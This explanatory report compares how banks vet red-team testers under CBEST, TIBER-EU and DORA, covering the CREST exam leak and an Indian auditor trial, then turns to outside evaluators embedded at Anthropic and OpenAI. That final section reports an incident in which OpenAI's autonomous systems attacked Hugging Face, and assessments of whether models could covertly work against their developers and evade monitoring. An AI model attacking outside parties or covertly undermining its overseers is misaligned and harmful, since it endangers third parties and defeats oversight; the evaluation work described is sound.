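The main advantage of this model is that the Bank and CREST do the difficult checking once, and every bank can rely on it. Wexcombe still has to interview the companies, because the register doesn't show which of them understand its payment system. But even if it chose badly, it would get a company that had met a common standard.

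### Case-by-case checks in the EU

Article 27 of DORA sets the EU's basic conditions for testers, who must be highly suitable and reputable, have proven expertise, provide independent assurance that they manage risks soundly, and carry professional indemnity insurance. They must also either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework.

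Article 27 of DORA allows testers who are not accredited if they follow a code of conduct. CREST's *TLPT Under DORA* (2025) overstates the article by presenting it as an explicit requirement to use accredited testers, although CREST's own summary of it includes the code-of-conduct option. CREST accredits testing companies, so it has an interest in the stricter reading.

Regulation 2025/1190 turns DORA's general conditions into figures that a bank can check:

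| Requirement | Threat intelligence provider | External red team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References from previous assignments | At least 3 | At least 5 |
| Smallest permitted team | A manager and one other person | A manager and two testers |
| Manager's experience | At least 5 years | At least 5 years |
| Other members' experience | At least 2 years | At least 2 years each |
| Assignments in which the team has taken part, combined | At least 3 | At least 5 |
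| Insurance | Must cover misconduct and negligence | Must cover misconduct and negligence |

The companies must also supply detailed CVs and copies of certificates that are appropriate by "recognised market standards", but the European Commission doesn't name any certificate. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework Services Procurement Guidelines* (2018) listed three CREST certificates alongside others, including one from the training company Offensive Security. A CREST certificate therefore helps a tester qualify in the EU but isn't required.

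The bank must also check for conflicts of interest. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025), a company can't work on the test if its other services to the bank, past or present, might unduly influence its judgement. If the bank believes that an earlier conflict has ended, both it and the company must be able to prove it. The test manager can ask for more documents and object if the evidence isn't conclusive. One company may supply both the intelligence and the red team, but it must keep the two groups of staff separate.

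The bank records its assessment for the test manager, who can block the contract but doesn't recommend companies. The test manager and the head of the control team must agree to any later changes to either team. Without this rule, a company could win the contract with the CVs of its best people and then send others.

Asking for a quotation can reveal the test to the bank's defenders. The ECB notes that people in the security business often know each other, so an employee of the testing company may have a friend among the defenders. The ECB recommends that the company use a code name for the bank in its internal discussions and in the quotation.

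These checks are strong on independence and reasonably good on experience. They are weaker on knowledge, because a CV shows how long someone has worked but not how well. The ECB's 2018 guidelines advised banks not to rely on certificates alone and to talk to the testers about what they know. This is good advice for a bank whose specialists can judge the answers, but Wexcombe's control team might hire a red team only once every three years and have little practice at assessing one.

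### What counts as experience

The Regulation's figures also leave open what kind of experience counts. The references and the years must relate to "penetration testing and red team testing". Someone who spent most of five years looking for flaws in individual websites might claim to qualify as a manager, despite having led few secret attacks on a whole organisation. The European Commission seems aware of this risk. In the Regulation's introduction, it tells firms to make sure that testers can carry out intelligence-led red team tests and not only ordinary penetration tests.

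The ECB's 2018 guidelines were stricter on this point. They called for five references from intelligence-led red team tests specifically, and for a red team manager with five years of experience in red teaming, including three years managing such tests in the financial industry. The newer rules give the test manager fewer grounds for objecting to an applicant with the wrong kind of experience, but they let more companies compete for the work.

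### Exceptions

In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire companies that don't meet all the requirements in the table. The European Commission expects the bank to show that it couldn't find qualified ones, to reduce the extra risks and to record how it did so. Under the ECB's guidance, the bank must first discuss the matter with the test manager, who can still refuse.

Some requirements allow no exceptions. Testers must remove their malware afterwards and must not interrupt a critical function on purpose. The bank can't waive insurance either, because DORA itself requires it and the Regulation only fills in DORA's details.

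Suppose a payment company in a small member state needs testers who can write convincing emails in the local language, and the only ones available have worked on three assignments instead of the required five. The company might hire them but add an experienced manager from elsewhere and require the control team's permission before each step on a live system. This would be a reasonable use of the exception, but a bank could not justify using it simply because it preferred a cheaper testing company.

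### Testers on the firm's own staff

DORA requires significant banks to use external testers for every test. The EU firms that may use their own employees as the red team are therefore mainly insurers, payment companies, trading venues and the smaller banks that national authorities supervise.

The authority has to approve the arrangement and be satisfied that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. Under Regulation 2025/1190, the firm must also:

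- have a written policy for judging its testers' suitability, competence and possible conflicts, and for training them;
- provide a team of at least three people, including a leader;
- use only people who have worked for the firm, or for its group's technology company, for the previous 12 months;
- make sure that the test doesn't weaken its ordinary defences by taking staff away from them;
- disclose the use of internal testers in the first project documents, the red team's report and the final summary.

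The 12-month rule presumably stops a firm from hiring outsiders for a single test and calling them employees. The intelligence provider must always be external, so the firm's own staff never choose both which threat to simulate and how to attack.

Every third test must use external testers. The European Commission counts a team of employees and outsiders as internal, so a firm can't meet this requirement by adding one consultant to its own team. A firm tested every three years could still go nine years between fully external red teams.

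Internal testers know the firm's systems and cost less to bring in, but they may share the defenders' assumptions. An employee who helped to design the log-in system might not think of attacking it, or might not want to embarrass a colleague. The ECB's guidance favours outsiders because they bring a fresh, independent view and probably have more up-to-date skills. DORA allows internal testers at smaller firms but not at the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

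### The EU accreditation that did not arrive

The EU originally planned to move towards the British model. When the ECB published TIBER-EU in May 2018, it wanted banks to hire companies accredited through a formal TIBER-EU process. Each bank would do its own checks until a suitable organisation existed to run the accreditation, and all banks would then rely on that organisation.

The procurement guidelines of August 2018 repeated the plan and left it to the TIBER-EU Knowledge Centre to announce when there was enough capacity. National authorities could help by accrediting companies themselves or by working with industry bodies that already did so. If neither was possible, they could design self-assessment forms for companies.

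No such announcement followed. Under the ECB's guidance of January 2025, which replaced the 2018 guidelines, banks and test managers do the checking, and the guidance doesn't describe this as temporary. The ECB doesn't appear to have explained the change publicly, so its reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances.

The most likely reason for not requiring accreditation is a shortage of qualified people. Kleijmeer and colleagues found that this was the main reason some authorities didn't require it, and most of the authorities they surveyed reported a limited supply of cyber experts. If only a few companies can do the work, an accreditation rule may leave banks waiting for them or paying whatever they ask. Hong Kong relaxed its accreditation requirement in June 2018, allowing banks to carefully assess a company's expertise and experience instead and document the result, much as EU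 banks do now. Hong Kong's authorities also set up a local training and certification scheme to produce more specialists.

A few authorities expected the shortage to pass, because companies would start to offer these tests once regulators required them. These authorities said this had already happened in Britain. But Britain's financial industry pays well, and Kleijmeer and colleagues report a worry that it draws specialists away from telecommunications and energy, on which banks depend. They also mention the risk that experts will gather in large economies, leaving fewer in small ones.

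That second risk is more serious for the EU than for Britain. Common accreditation might have favoured large companies from a few countries, leaving some banks to be tested by people who don't speak their staff's language. By 2025, DORA was also about to make the tests compulsory, so a new barrier for testers would have cut supply just as demand rose.

However, a shortage of experts is also an argument for accreditation. Significant banks undergo about 35 tests a year, each with an intelligence provider and a red team, so banks and test managers have to make roughly 70 checks. Many of these will probably be of the same companies. A central body could check each company's skills and insurance once, leaving the individual bank to check only for conflicts of interest. This would save time for test managers, who are also scarce.

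The EU's size probably made such a body harder to set up. The Bank of England could work with one industry organisation in one country. In the EU, national authorities would have had to agree on who should accredit companies and by what standard, and TIBER-EU was voluntary for them until DORA applied. DORA then made it less urgent to set one up by accepting a code of conduct instead of certification. The plan may not have been abandoned, because DORA also mentions accreditation bodies, which leaves room for a member state to create one later.

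### A skilled new company under both models

Larkmoor is an invented testing company that Wexcombe would like to hire as a red team. Its three founders left a large competitor last year, after working together there on a dozen red team tests. The manager has eight years of experience and the other two have four each. Larkmoor itself has completed two engagements, both red team tests of medium-sized insurers. It has insurance, follows a formal code of conduct and has never worked for Wexcombe.

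In Britain, Wexcombe couldn't hire Larkmoor for a CBEST test, because Larkmoor isn't on the register. The CBEST guide has no exception for promising newcomers, so the approval of Wexcombe's own experts makes no difference. Larkmoor would have to join CREST, make sure its staff held the attack manager and attack specialist certificates, and meet the Bank of England's other requirements. The guide doesn't list all of these additional requirements, so it's unclear whether Larkmoor's two engagements would be enough. If the Bank approved Larkmoor, any British firm due for a CBEST test could hire it.

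Now suppose that Wexcombe is a significant bank in the EU. Larkmoor's people easily meet the requirements for individuals, and their dozen earlier tests count towards the team's combined experience. But under the ECB's guidance, the five references should be "at company/group level", and Larkmoor as a company has completed only two engagements. On this reading, the test manager would object and Wexcombe couldn't sign the contract.

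Wexcombe could argue that the guidance is stricter than the law. The Regulation requires "the external testers" to provide the references, but does not require the company to have carried out the assignments under its present name. Larkmoor could therefore produce five references if its founders' former clients would vouch for them. A test manager might accept these, especially since the rule is meant to keep inexperienced people away from live systems. Another could reasonably insist on the ECB's version, which also shows whether the new company can organise a long project and protect a client's secrets.

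The exception would probably not help, because Wexcombe would have to show that it couldn't find a qualified company, which is difficult for a large bank that can afford any of them. Larkmoor would do better to complete three more assignments for clients outside the compulsory scheme and then apply again. If it offered threat intelligence instead, it would need only one more reference, but its staff would need years of experience in intelligence work.

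Larkmoor might look for those clients abroad. The *TIBER-EU Framework Mapping Exercise* (2026), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, compares established schemes outside the EU with TIBER-EU in connection with the rule on previous assignments. The comparison should make it easier to decide whether a test in Hong Kong, for example, is similar enough to a TIBER-EU test to count as a previous assignment.

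If Wexcombe wanted one test to satisfy both the British and the EU authorities, Larkmoor would need to be on the register and have the references. The Bank of England recognises a cross-border test only if it meets the CBEST minimum criteria, and the ECB treats its own requirements as the minimum for a TIBER-EU test.

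## Where the accreditation model fails

The rules can keep out a capable newcomer such as Larkmoor, but it would be a more serious mistake to let in a company whose tests are poor. A bank's board and its supervisor have to rely on the red team's report because they did not carry out the attack themselves. Their reasons for trusting it come down to four premises:

- Qualified testers are skilled enough to imitate a serious attacker.
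- They report truthfully what they did and found.
- There are enough of them for all the banks that need a test.
- If a test is poor anyway, the supervisor will notice.

The European checks depend on the same premises, which also affect one another. When testers are scarce, for instance, banks may have to accept weaker ones, and supervisors' ability to recognise a poor test then matters more.

### Qualifications and skill

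CREST's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA* (2025) makes the industry's case for accreditation. CREST examines individual testers and reviews their company's policies, data security and quality checks. It argues that an individual certificate cannot replace this review, because two freelancers with the same certificate might run a test in completely different ways. It also warns that a less skilled team could miss serious weaknesses and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

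The warning is sound, but it applies to accredited companies too. An exam shows which companies passed, but Wexcombe needs to know which of those could get through its particular defences. CREST compares accredited companies with badly vetted ones, which are easy to outperform, and gives no figures on how well its exams predict the quality of a company's penetration tests.

Exams also tend to lag behind attackers. Examiners need time to write a question, try it out and agree on how to mark it, while a criminal group can change its methods in a week. If a tester qualified before criminals began deceiving helpdesk staff by phone, a bank cannot tell from the certificate how good the tester is at this kind of deception.

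CREST has acknowledged part of the problem. In a May 2024 presentation, it gave keeping its exams up to date as one reason for rebuilding them, and said the demand to modernise them dated back to 2020 (CREST, 2024). It was building a new platform for practical exams in 2023. It also wanted skilled, prepared people to be able to pass at the first attempt, which suggests that some had been failing for reasons other than a lack of skill. Failing good testers worsens the shortage without improving penetration tests.

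The threat intelligence provider is a partial safeguard because it describes what attackers are doing now, regardless of what the red team learned for its exams. The provider can tell the red team that criminals are impersonating employees on the phone, but it can't give the team the skill to do the same. Banks' interviews with red teams before hiring could test for that skill, if someone on the control team knows enough to judge the answers.

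### The leaked exam material

An exam is also less useful if candidates know in advance what is in it. In August 2020, CREST learned that someone had posted hundreds of files about two of its exams on Dropbox and GitHub. Some files carried the branding of NCC Group, a British security company and CREST member. The exams were for infrastructure and web application testers, and were not the simulated attack exams that CBEST requires.

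CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, and the National Cyber Security Centre assisted. Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, reports that the investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and found 25 files of concern among about 400. The 25 files included notes that candidates had put together after sitting an exam.

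CREST concluded that, on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and someone else had made notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer.

Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021). In its response, NCC Group (2021) cited findings that the conduct had not continued after 2014 and that there was no evidence that the company had known of or condoned it, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

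The case shows that candidates' promises of secrecy did not keep the exams secret, and that CREST could go about six years without learning of a breach. It doesn't show that anyone obtained a certificate by cheating. But the lack of evidence of an advantage is only partly reassuring, because a candidate who had revised from someone else's notes might have left no trace, especially after so long.

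CREST updated the exams as a precaution, although the leaked material was already out of date. It imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group, whose conduct did not meet the threshold for expulsion. It also decided to require members to make declarations about their training material. The chair of CREST's British arm, who was a director of NCC Group, took no part in the investigation.

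The panel that examined the investigator's report and made recommendations consisted of members of CREST's executive, which the member companies elect. Ian Glover, then CREST's president, defended the response as proportionate and pointed out that all members pay the same fee, so a large company has no extra financial influence. Equal fees address only financial influence. The panel's members were NCC Group's industry peers, who might have wanted to see a competitor punished or preferred a lenient precedent in case their own staff were investigated next.

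Outsiders cannot easily judge whether either motive mattered. CREST published a final statement and a report in August 2021, but it had said in May that the investigator's full report would stay confidential to protect those who contributed, according to The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). That promise may well have persuaded witnesses to talk. The SANS Institute, which awards competing certificates, told Muncaster that outside bodies should accredit and frequently audit certification bodies. The Bank of England could do this itself for CBEST, since it has already assessed the exams and reviewed CREST's procedures.

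### Testers whom the bank chooses and pays

Wexcombe selects and pays its red team. If the red team captures every flag, the control team faces months of repairs and a difficult meeting with the board. A testing company that hopes for more work from Wexcombe therefore has a reason to test it less rigorously.

A red team could go easy on a bank without writing anything false. It might drop a promising route as soon as the control team calls it risky, spend an extra week on phishing emails that it doesn't expect to work, or describe a serious weakness in mild language. Any of these choices could also be an honest professional judgement, which makes them hard to challenge.

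The Bank of England lists four ways in which a bank might manipulate a CBEST test to get a better result. The right-hand column suggests how each could escape notice:

| What the bank might do | Who is likeliest to notice | Why they might miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave vulnerable or important systems out of the scope | The supervisor | It may not know that an old server still handles payments |
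| Warn the defenders or the people who run the systems | The red team | A warned defender looks much like a good one |
| Alter the final reports | The red team | The bank may ask for softer wording before there is a draft to compare |
| Press the testers for a favourable result | The red team | It will notice, but may want the bank's next contract |

The duties of testers and banks to report each other are most useful when the two disagree. If a bank thinks its red team is exaggerating, it has good reason to complain. But if the bank wants mild findings and the red team wants the bank's business, neither gains by reporting the other. A red team that reported its client would probably lose that client, and other banks might hear about it.

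A company caught cheating could lose its accreditation and with it all its CBEST work, which should deter most companies if they think discovery is likely. CREST accepts that accredited companies are "not immune to wrongdoing", but believes that vetting and oversight make wrongdoing far less likely. The Bank of England's list describes possibilities to watch for, and is not evidence that any of them is common.

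### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own examiners comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with Gujarat's environmental regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's air and water, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The rules required auditors to have specified qualifications and renew their accreditation every two years. They also barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

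The trial covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which for most of them was less than honest measurements would have cost.
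- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

To find out how many reports were false under the old system, the researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at some of those factories, without telling the auditors this might happen. They found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention from the regulator than readings far below it.

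Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under the two systems, so it did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

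The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A comparison outside the randomised design suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to banks

The trial undermines the idea that being qualified makes people report truthfully. Gujarat's auditors were certified under both systems, but their reports changed with who chose them, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work. CBEST and TIBER-EU let the bank choose and pay its testers, just as Gujarat's original system let firms choose and pay their auditors.

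But the 29% figure doesn't apply to bank tests, where there are good reasons to expect less dishonesty. Gujarat's regulator distrusted the audits so much that it barely used them, whereas bank supervisors comment on the scenarios and hear from the red team about once a week. A factory that exceeded the limit could face a fine or closure, while a threat-led test has no pass mark. Pollution mainly harms a factory's neighbours, but a bank that avoids finding a weakness may itself be harmed when criminals find it.

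When factories paid auditors less than the measurements would cost, someone could have guessed from the fees that auditors were skipping some of them. Supervisors could check red teams' bids in the same way. The Bundesbank's figures suggest that a typical German test takes the red team about 100 person-days, so a company that offers to test Wexcombe in 30 should have to explain how.

The repeated measurements would be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can sample the same chimney ten days after the auditor and compare the numbers, but a second red team would need months, and the bank might have repaired the weaknesses or alerted its defenders before the second test began. Duflo and colleagues calculated how many reassuring pollution audits were wrong, but nobody can do the same for bank tests without such a check.

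### Too few testers, and the same ones again

Banks have complained of a shortage of experts, and so have most of the authorities that Kleijmeer and colleagues surveyed. AFME, which lobbies for banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, raised concerns about the availability of external testers when it commented on the draft EU rules. It wanted the largest banks to be free to use their own staff, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Others who commented on the draft also thought the requirements for testers were too strict for the number of companies available.

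None of these complaints included figures for waiting times, fees or the number of teams, so the size of the shortage is unclear. The ECB describes problems that could arise even if there were enough testers overall. A small testing company may not have enough people during the holidays, and frequent staff changes can damage a test that lasts for months. Language limits the choice further, since a London specialist who doesn't speak Portuguese may be of little use to a bank in Lisbon.

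A bank that finds a good testing company will want to hire it again. The company knows the bank's systems, so it needs less explanation and is less likely to break something by accident. But it may also try the attack routes that worked last time and overlook the ones it missed. If the bank followed its advice on repairs, the company would be testing its own recommendations.

The ECB "highly" recommends a new provider for every test. In its review of the 2025 tests, the Bank of England strongly encourages banks to change providers between CBEST tests, to bring in different methods and avoid relying too much on one provider. It also promises "increased scrutiny" when they don't. Some banks presumably reuse the same provider, since the Bank of England would otherwise have little reason to announce this.

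The shortage of testing companies may be why supervisors scrutinise repeat use of the same company rather than ban it. Suppose that eight companies could test Wexcombe, but two have sold it security products, two have no team free this year and one carried out the last test. The remaining three may all be weaker than the company that carried out the last test, so a supervisor who insisted on a change could end up with a worse test.

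Rotation also does little about concentration across the industry. If four companies carried out all the CBEST tests, banks could switch testers every time, but an attack method that none of the four had mastered would still go untested everywhere. Rotation does not guarantee honesty either. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from filing false reports, and an auditor known to be lenient could always find another factory.

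### Would the supervisor notice a poor test?

If a red team gets into a bank without help, it has shown that an attacker could do the same, even if the team is mediocre. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret, because the bank may be secure or the team may not have been good enough.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a capable attacker could breach 70 banks out of 100. A strong red team succeeds against 90% of those 70 banks, and a weak team against 40%. Neither can breach the other 30. If each kind of team tested all 100 banks, the results would be:

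| Red team | Breachable banks it fails to breach | Secure banks | Tests without a breach | Share of those banks that are breachable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 7 | 30 | 37 | 19% |
| Weak | 42 | 30 | 72 | 58% |
| Equally likely to be either | 24.5 | 30 | 54.5 | 45% |

If *s* is the team's success rate against breachable banks, the chance that a bank is breachable after the team fails to breach it is 0.7 × (1 − *s*) ÷ [0.7 × (1 − *s*) + 0.3].

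Before the test, the supervisor would put the chance that Wexcombe can be breached at 70%. If a strong team then fails to get in, the chance drops to 19%. If a weak team fails, it drops only to 58%, so the bank has learned very little from a test that took most of a year. If the supervisor has no idea which kind of team Wexcombe hired, a failed attempt lowers the chance to 45%.

The weak team also finishes more tests without a breach, 72 in 100 against 37 for the strong team. A bank that cared only about appearances would therefore prefer the weak team. For the same reason, a test without a breach should make the supervisor a little more suspicious of the testers. If weak and strong teams are equally common, the chance that the team is weak rises from 50% to 66% after a test without a breach.

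If better accreditation raised the proportion of strong teams from half to 80%, the 45% would fall to 32%. If strong and weak teams were still equally common, but better supervision meant that half of the weak teams' tests were recognised and rejected, it would fall to 38%. Either improvement alone would leave the figure well above the 19% it would be if the supervisor knew the team was strong.

In real tests, the red team's report describes its progress through each scenario as well as whether it got in, so a careful reader would look at what the team tried. Twenty serious but failed attempts by different routes are some evidence that the bank is secure, unlike three attempts and a long wait. But the red team itself supplies most of this information, and in Britain the supervisor reads it without the technical details.

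The blue team's report, which the EU's rules require, is a better check. If the red team says it attacked the payment gateway for two weeks but the blue team's records contain only an afternoon's activity, the test manager can ask about the discrepancy. The check is imperfect because a skilled red team tries to avoid leaving traces, so a gap in the records could mean either that the team evaded detection or that it did no work during that time.

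Supervisors could also judge the testers directly. Kleijmeer and colleagues found that formal assessments of testing companies were uncommon in 2019. Under TIBER-EU, all the parties were asked to give each other feedback after a test, which can reveal poor communication or missed deadlines. This feedback is less likely to reveal a lack of effort, because a bank may praise testers who went easy on it.

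A better approach would be to compare companies over many tests. With the numbers above, a strong team would breach about 63% of all banks and a weak one 28%. After four tests, the strong team would have two or three breaches and the weak team one, a difference that could easily be luck. After twelve, the strong team would have seven or eight and the weak team three or four, a gap worth investigating. Only the authorities see enough tests to make this comparison. They would have to adjust for the difficulty of each bank and the number of leg-ups, and they would be wise not to publish a ranking, because it would tempt red teams to chase easy breaches.

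### Remedies and their costs

The supervisor could assign the red team, as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. Wexcombe could then no longer look for a lenient company, and a reputation for leniency would stop attracting clients. Financial supervision already has a precedent for this, since British law lets regulators appoint a skilled person at a firm's expense.

A supervisor that assigned the testing company would share responsibility for the choice. If the assigned team crashed the payment gateway, Wexcombe could fairly say that it had not wanted that company. The control team might also be less open with testers it had not chosen, and purely random assignment could send a team to a bank whose systems or language it doesn't know. The supervisor might instead name three suitable companies without conflicts of interest and let the bank pick one. The bank would then keep some responsibility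 for the choice but couldn't pick the weakest company on the market.

Pooled fees would remove the direct payment from bank to tester. Banks due for a test would pay into a fund, which would pay the testers enough for thorough work. The Netherlands, Belgium and Denmark provide a small precedent, since firms there contribute to the authorities' costs of running the programme, though not to a common fund for testers. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial didn't show whether factories would have accepted a levy.

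Someone would have to run the pool and set the price of each test, since testing a global bank takes more work than testing a payment company. Testers with a guaranteed fee might also do as little as possible. Wexcombe could still reward a lenient testing company with other work, such as a contract to monitor its network. To prevent this, the pool would need to bar the company from selling anything else to the bank for a year or two, which some companies would refuse to accept.

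Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform supported one another. Higher fees alone might not have worked, because factories could have made side payments if nobody was checking. Checks alone would have been a weak incentive while factories could still choose auditors known for leniency. Banking authorities that adopted only the cheapest part should therefore not expect the full effect.

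A repeat test by a second team would be the most direct check. Suppose a team of unknown quality has failed to breach Wexcombe, leaving a 45% chance that the bank is breachable. If a different team of unknown quality also fails, the chance falls to 22%. If the same team tries again and fails, it falls only to 30%, because a weak team would be weak in both tests. This difference is also a reason to rotate teams. These figures assume that the bank hasn't changed between tests and that the second team wasn't chosen for the same weaknesses.

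Repeating every test would double the demand for scarce red teams and expose live systems to a second attack. Repeating a random fifth, as in Gujarat, would be more realistic. This would have added two or three tests to the 13 British ones in 2025, and would add about seven a year to the ECB's roughly 35. The second team could save time by starting from inside the network and concentrating on one scenario. Tests that weren't repeated should also improve, because every red team would know that another might follow it.

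If the second team got in where the first had not, the first might have been careless, or Wexcombe might have installed new software in between. To help tell which, the authorities could have the second team examine the first team's records inside the bank, where the technical details remain available, and try the routes the first team left unexplored. One case would prove little about a company. After several years of random repeats, the authorities would have an estimate of how often a test without a breach is wrong, and could then decide whether assigning testers and pooling fees would be worth the trouble.

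## Who tests AI developers now, and on whose authority

A large bank undergoes a threat-led test because its supervisor asks for one, but the companies that build the most advanced AI mostly decide for themselves whether to let outsiders test their systems. In late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Public bodies in Britain and the EU also test AI models or have the legal power to do so.

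These arrangements differ in who chooses the tester, who pays, who sets the scope, who sees the full results, and who can compel the developer to fix problems.

### From finished models to work inside the company

Since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of its models before release, in which outside teams apply their own methods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, OpenAI listed the British and American government institutes and three private evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It gave testers early versions of o3 as well as the release candidates.

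Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and rules, which a test of the model alone does not cover. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but it can point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development than a final version would be tested.

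Some evaluators had already gone further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This is probably the closest AI testing has come to a red-team test of a bank, although a bank test takes far more effort than one person working for three weeks.

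In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both supported the idea. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These are promises by the companies, not legal requirements like those in DORA.

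### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company laptops and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". This is much broader than the access a red team has to a bank. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

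METR publishes its assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in categories the two agreed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how the models are built as examples. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may then say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what the passage contained.

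Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its authority. A bank examiner works for the supervisor, and the bank has to let the examiner in. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and a critical report from METR has no legal consequences of its own.

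A critical report can still have an effect. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of how its staff used the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed. In a bank test, the remediation plan would list such corrections with dates, but here they depended on Anthropic's willingness to make them and its knowledge that METR's criticism was public.

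### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does). A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is agreed only in outline.
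- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors have some say in the scope. METR, for example, will set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit can ask for more access as it goes along and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve the individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

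Under TIBER-EU, a test manager could object to a bank's choice of testers. OpenAI has good reason to exclude people who might leak its secrets, but nobody outside the company reviews its choice on the public's behalf.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This is better than having no one to appeal to, but every step remains within OpenAI's organisation.

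The access is also narrower than Altman promised. In September he spoke of "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

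These limits matter because employees may know where the problems are. An assessor judging whether a company's safety tests are any good depends much more on what staff are willing to say than a bank's red team does, because the red team's task is to get in without help.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the partners are credible and that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but that the programme falls short of the promise. This assessment seems fair.

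### What the companies can remove or delay

OpenAI can ask its assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request the removal even of evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", but in European bank testing the authority issues the attestation, not the tested firm.

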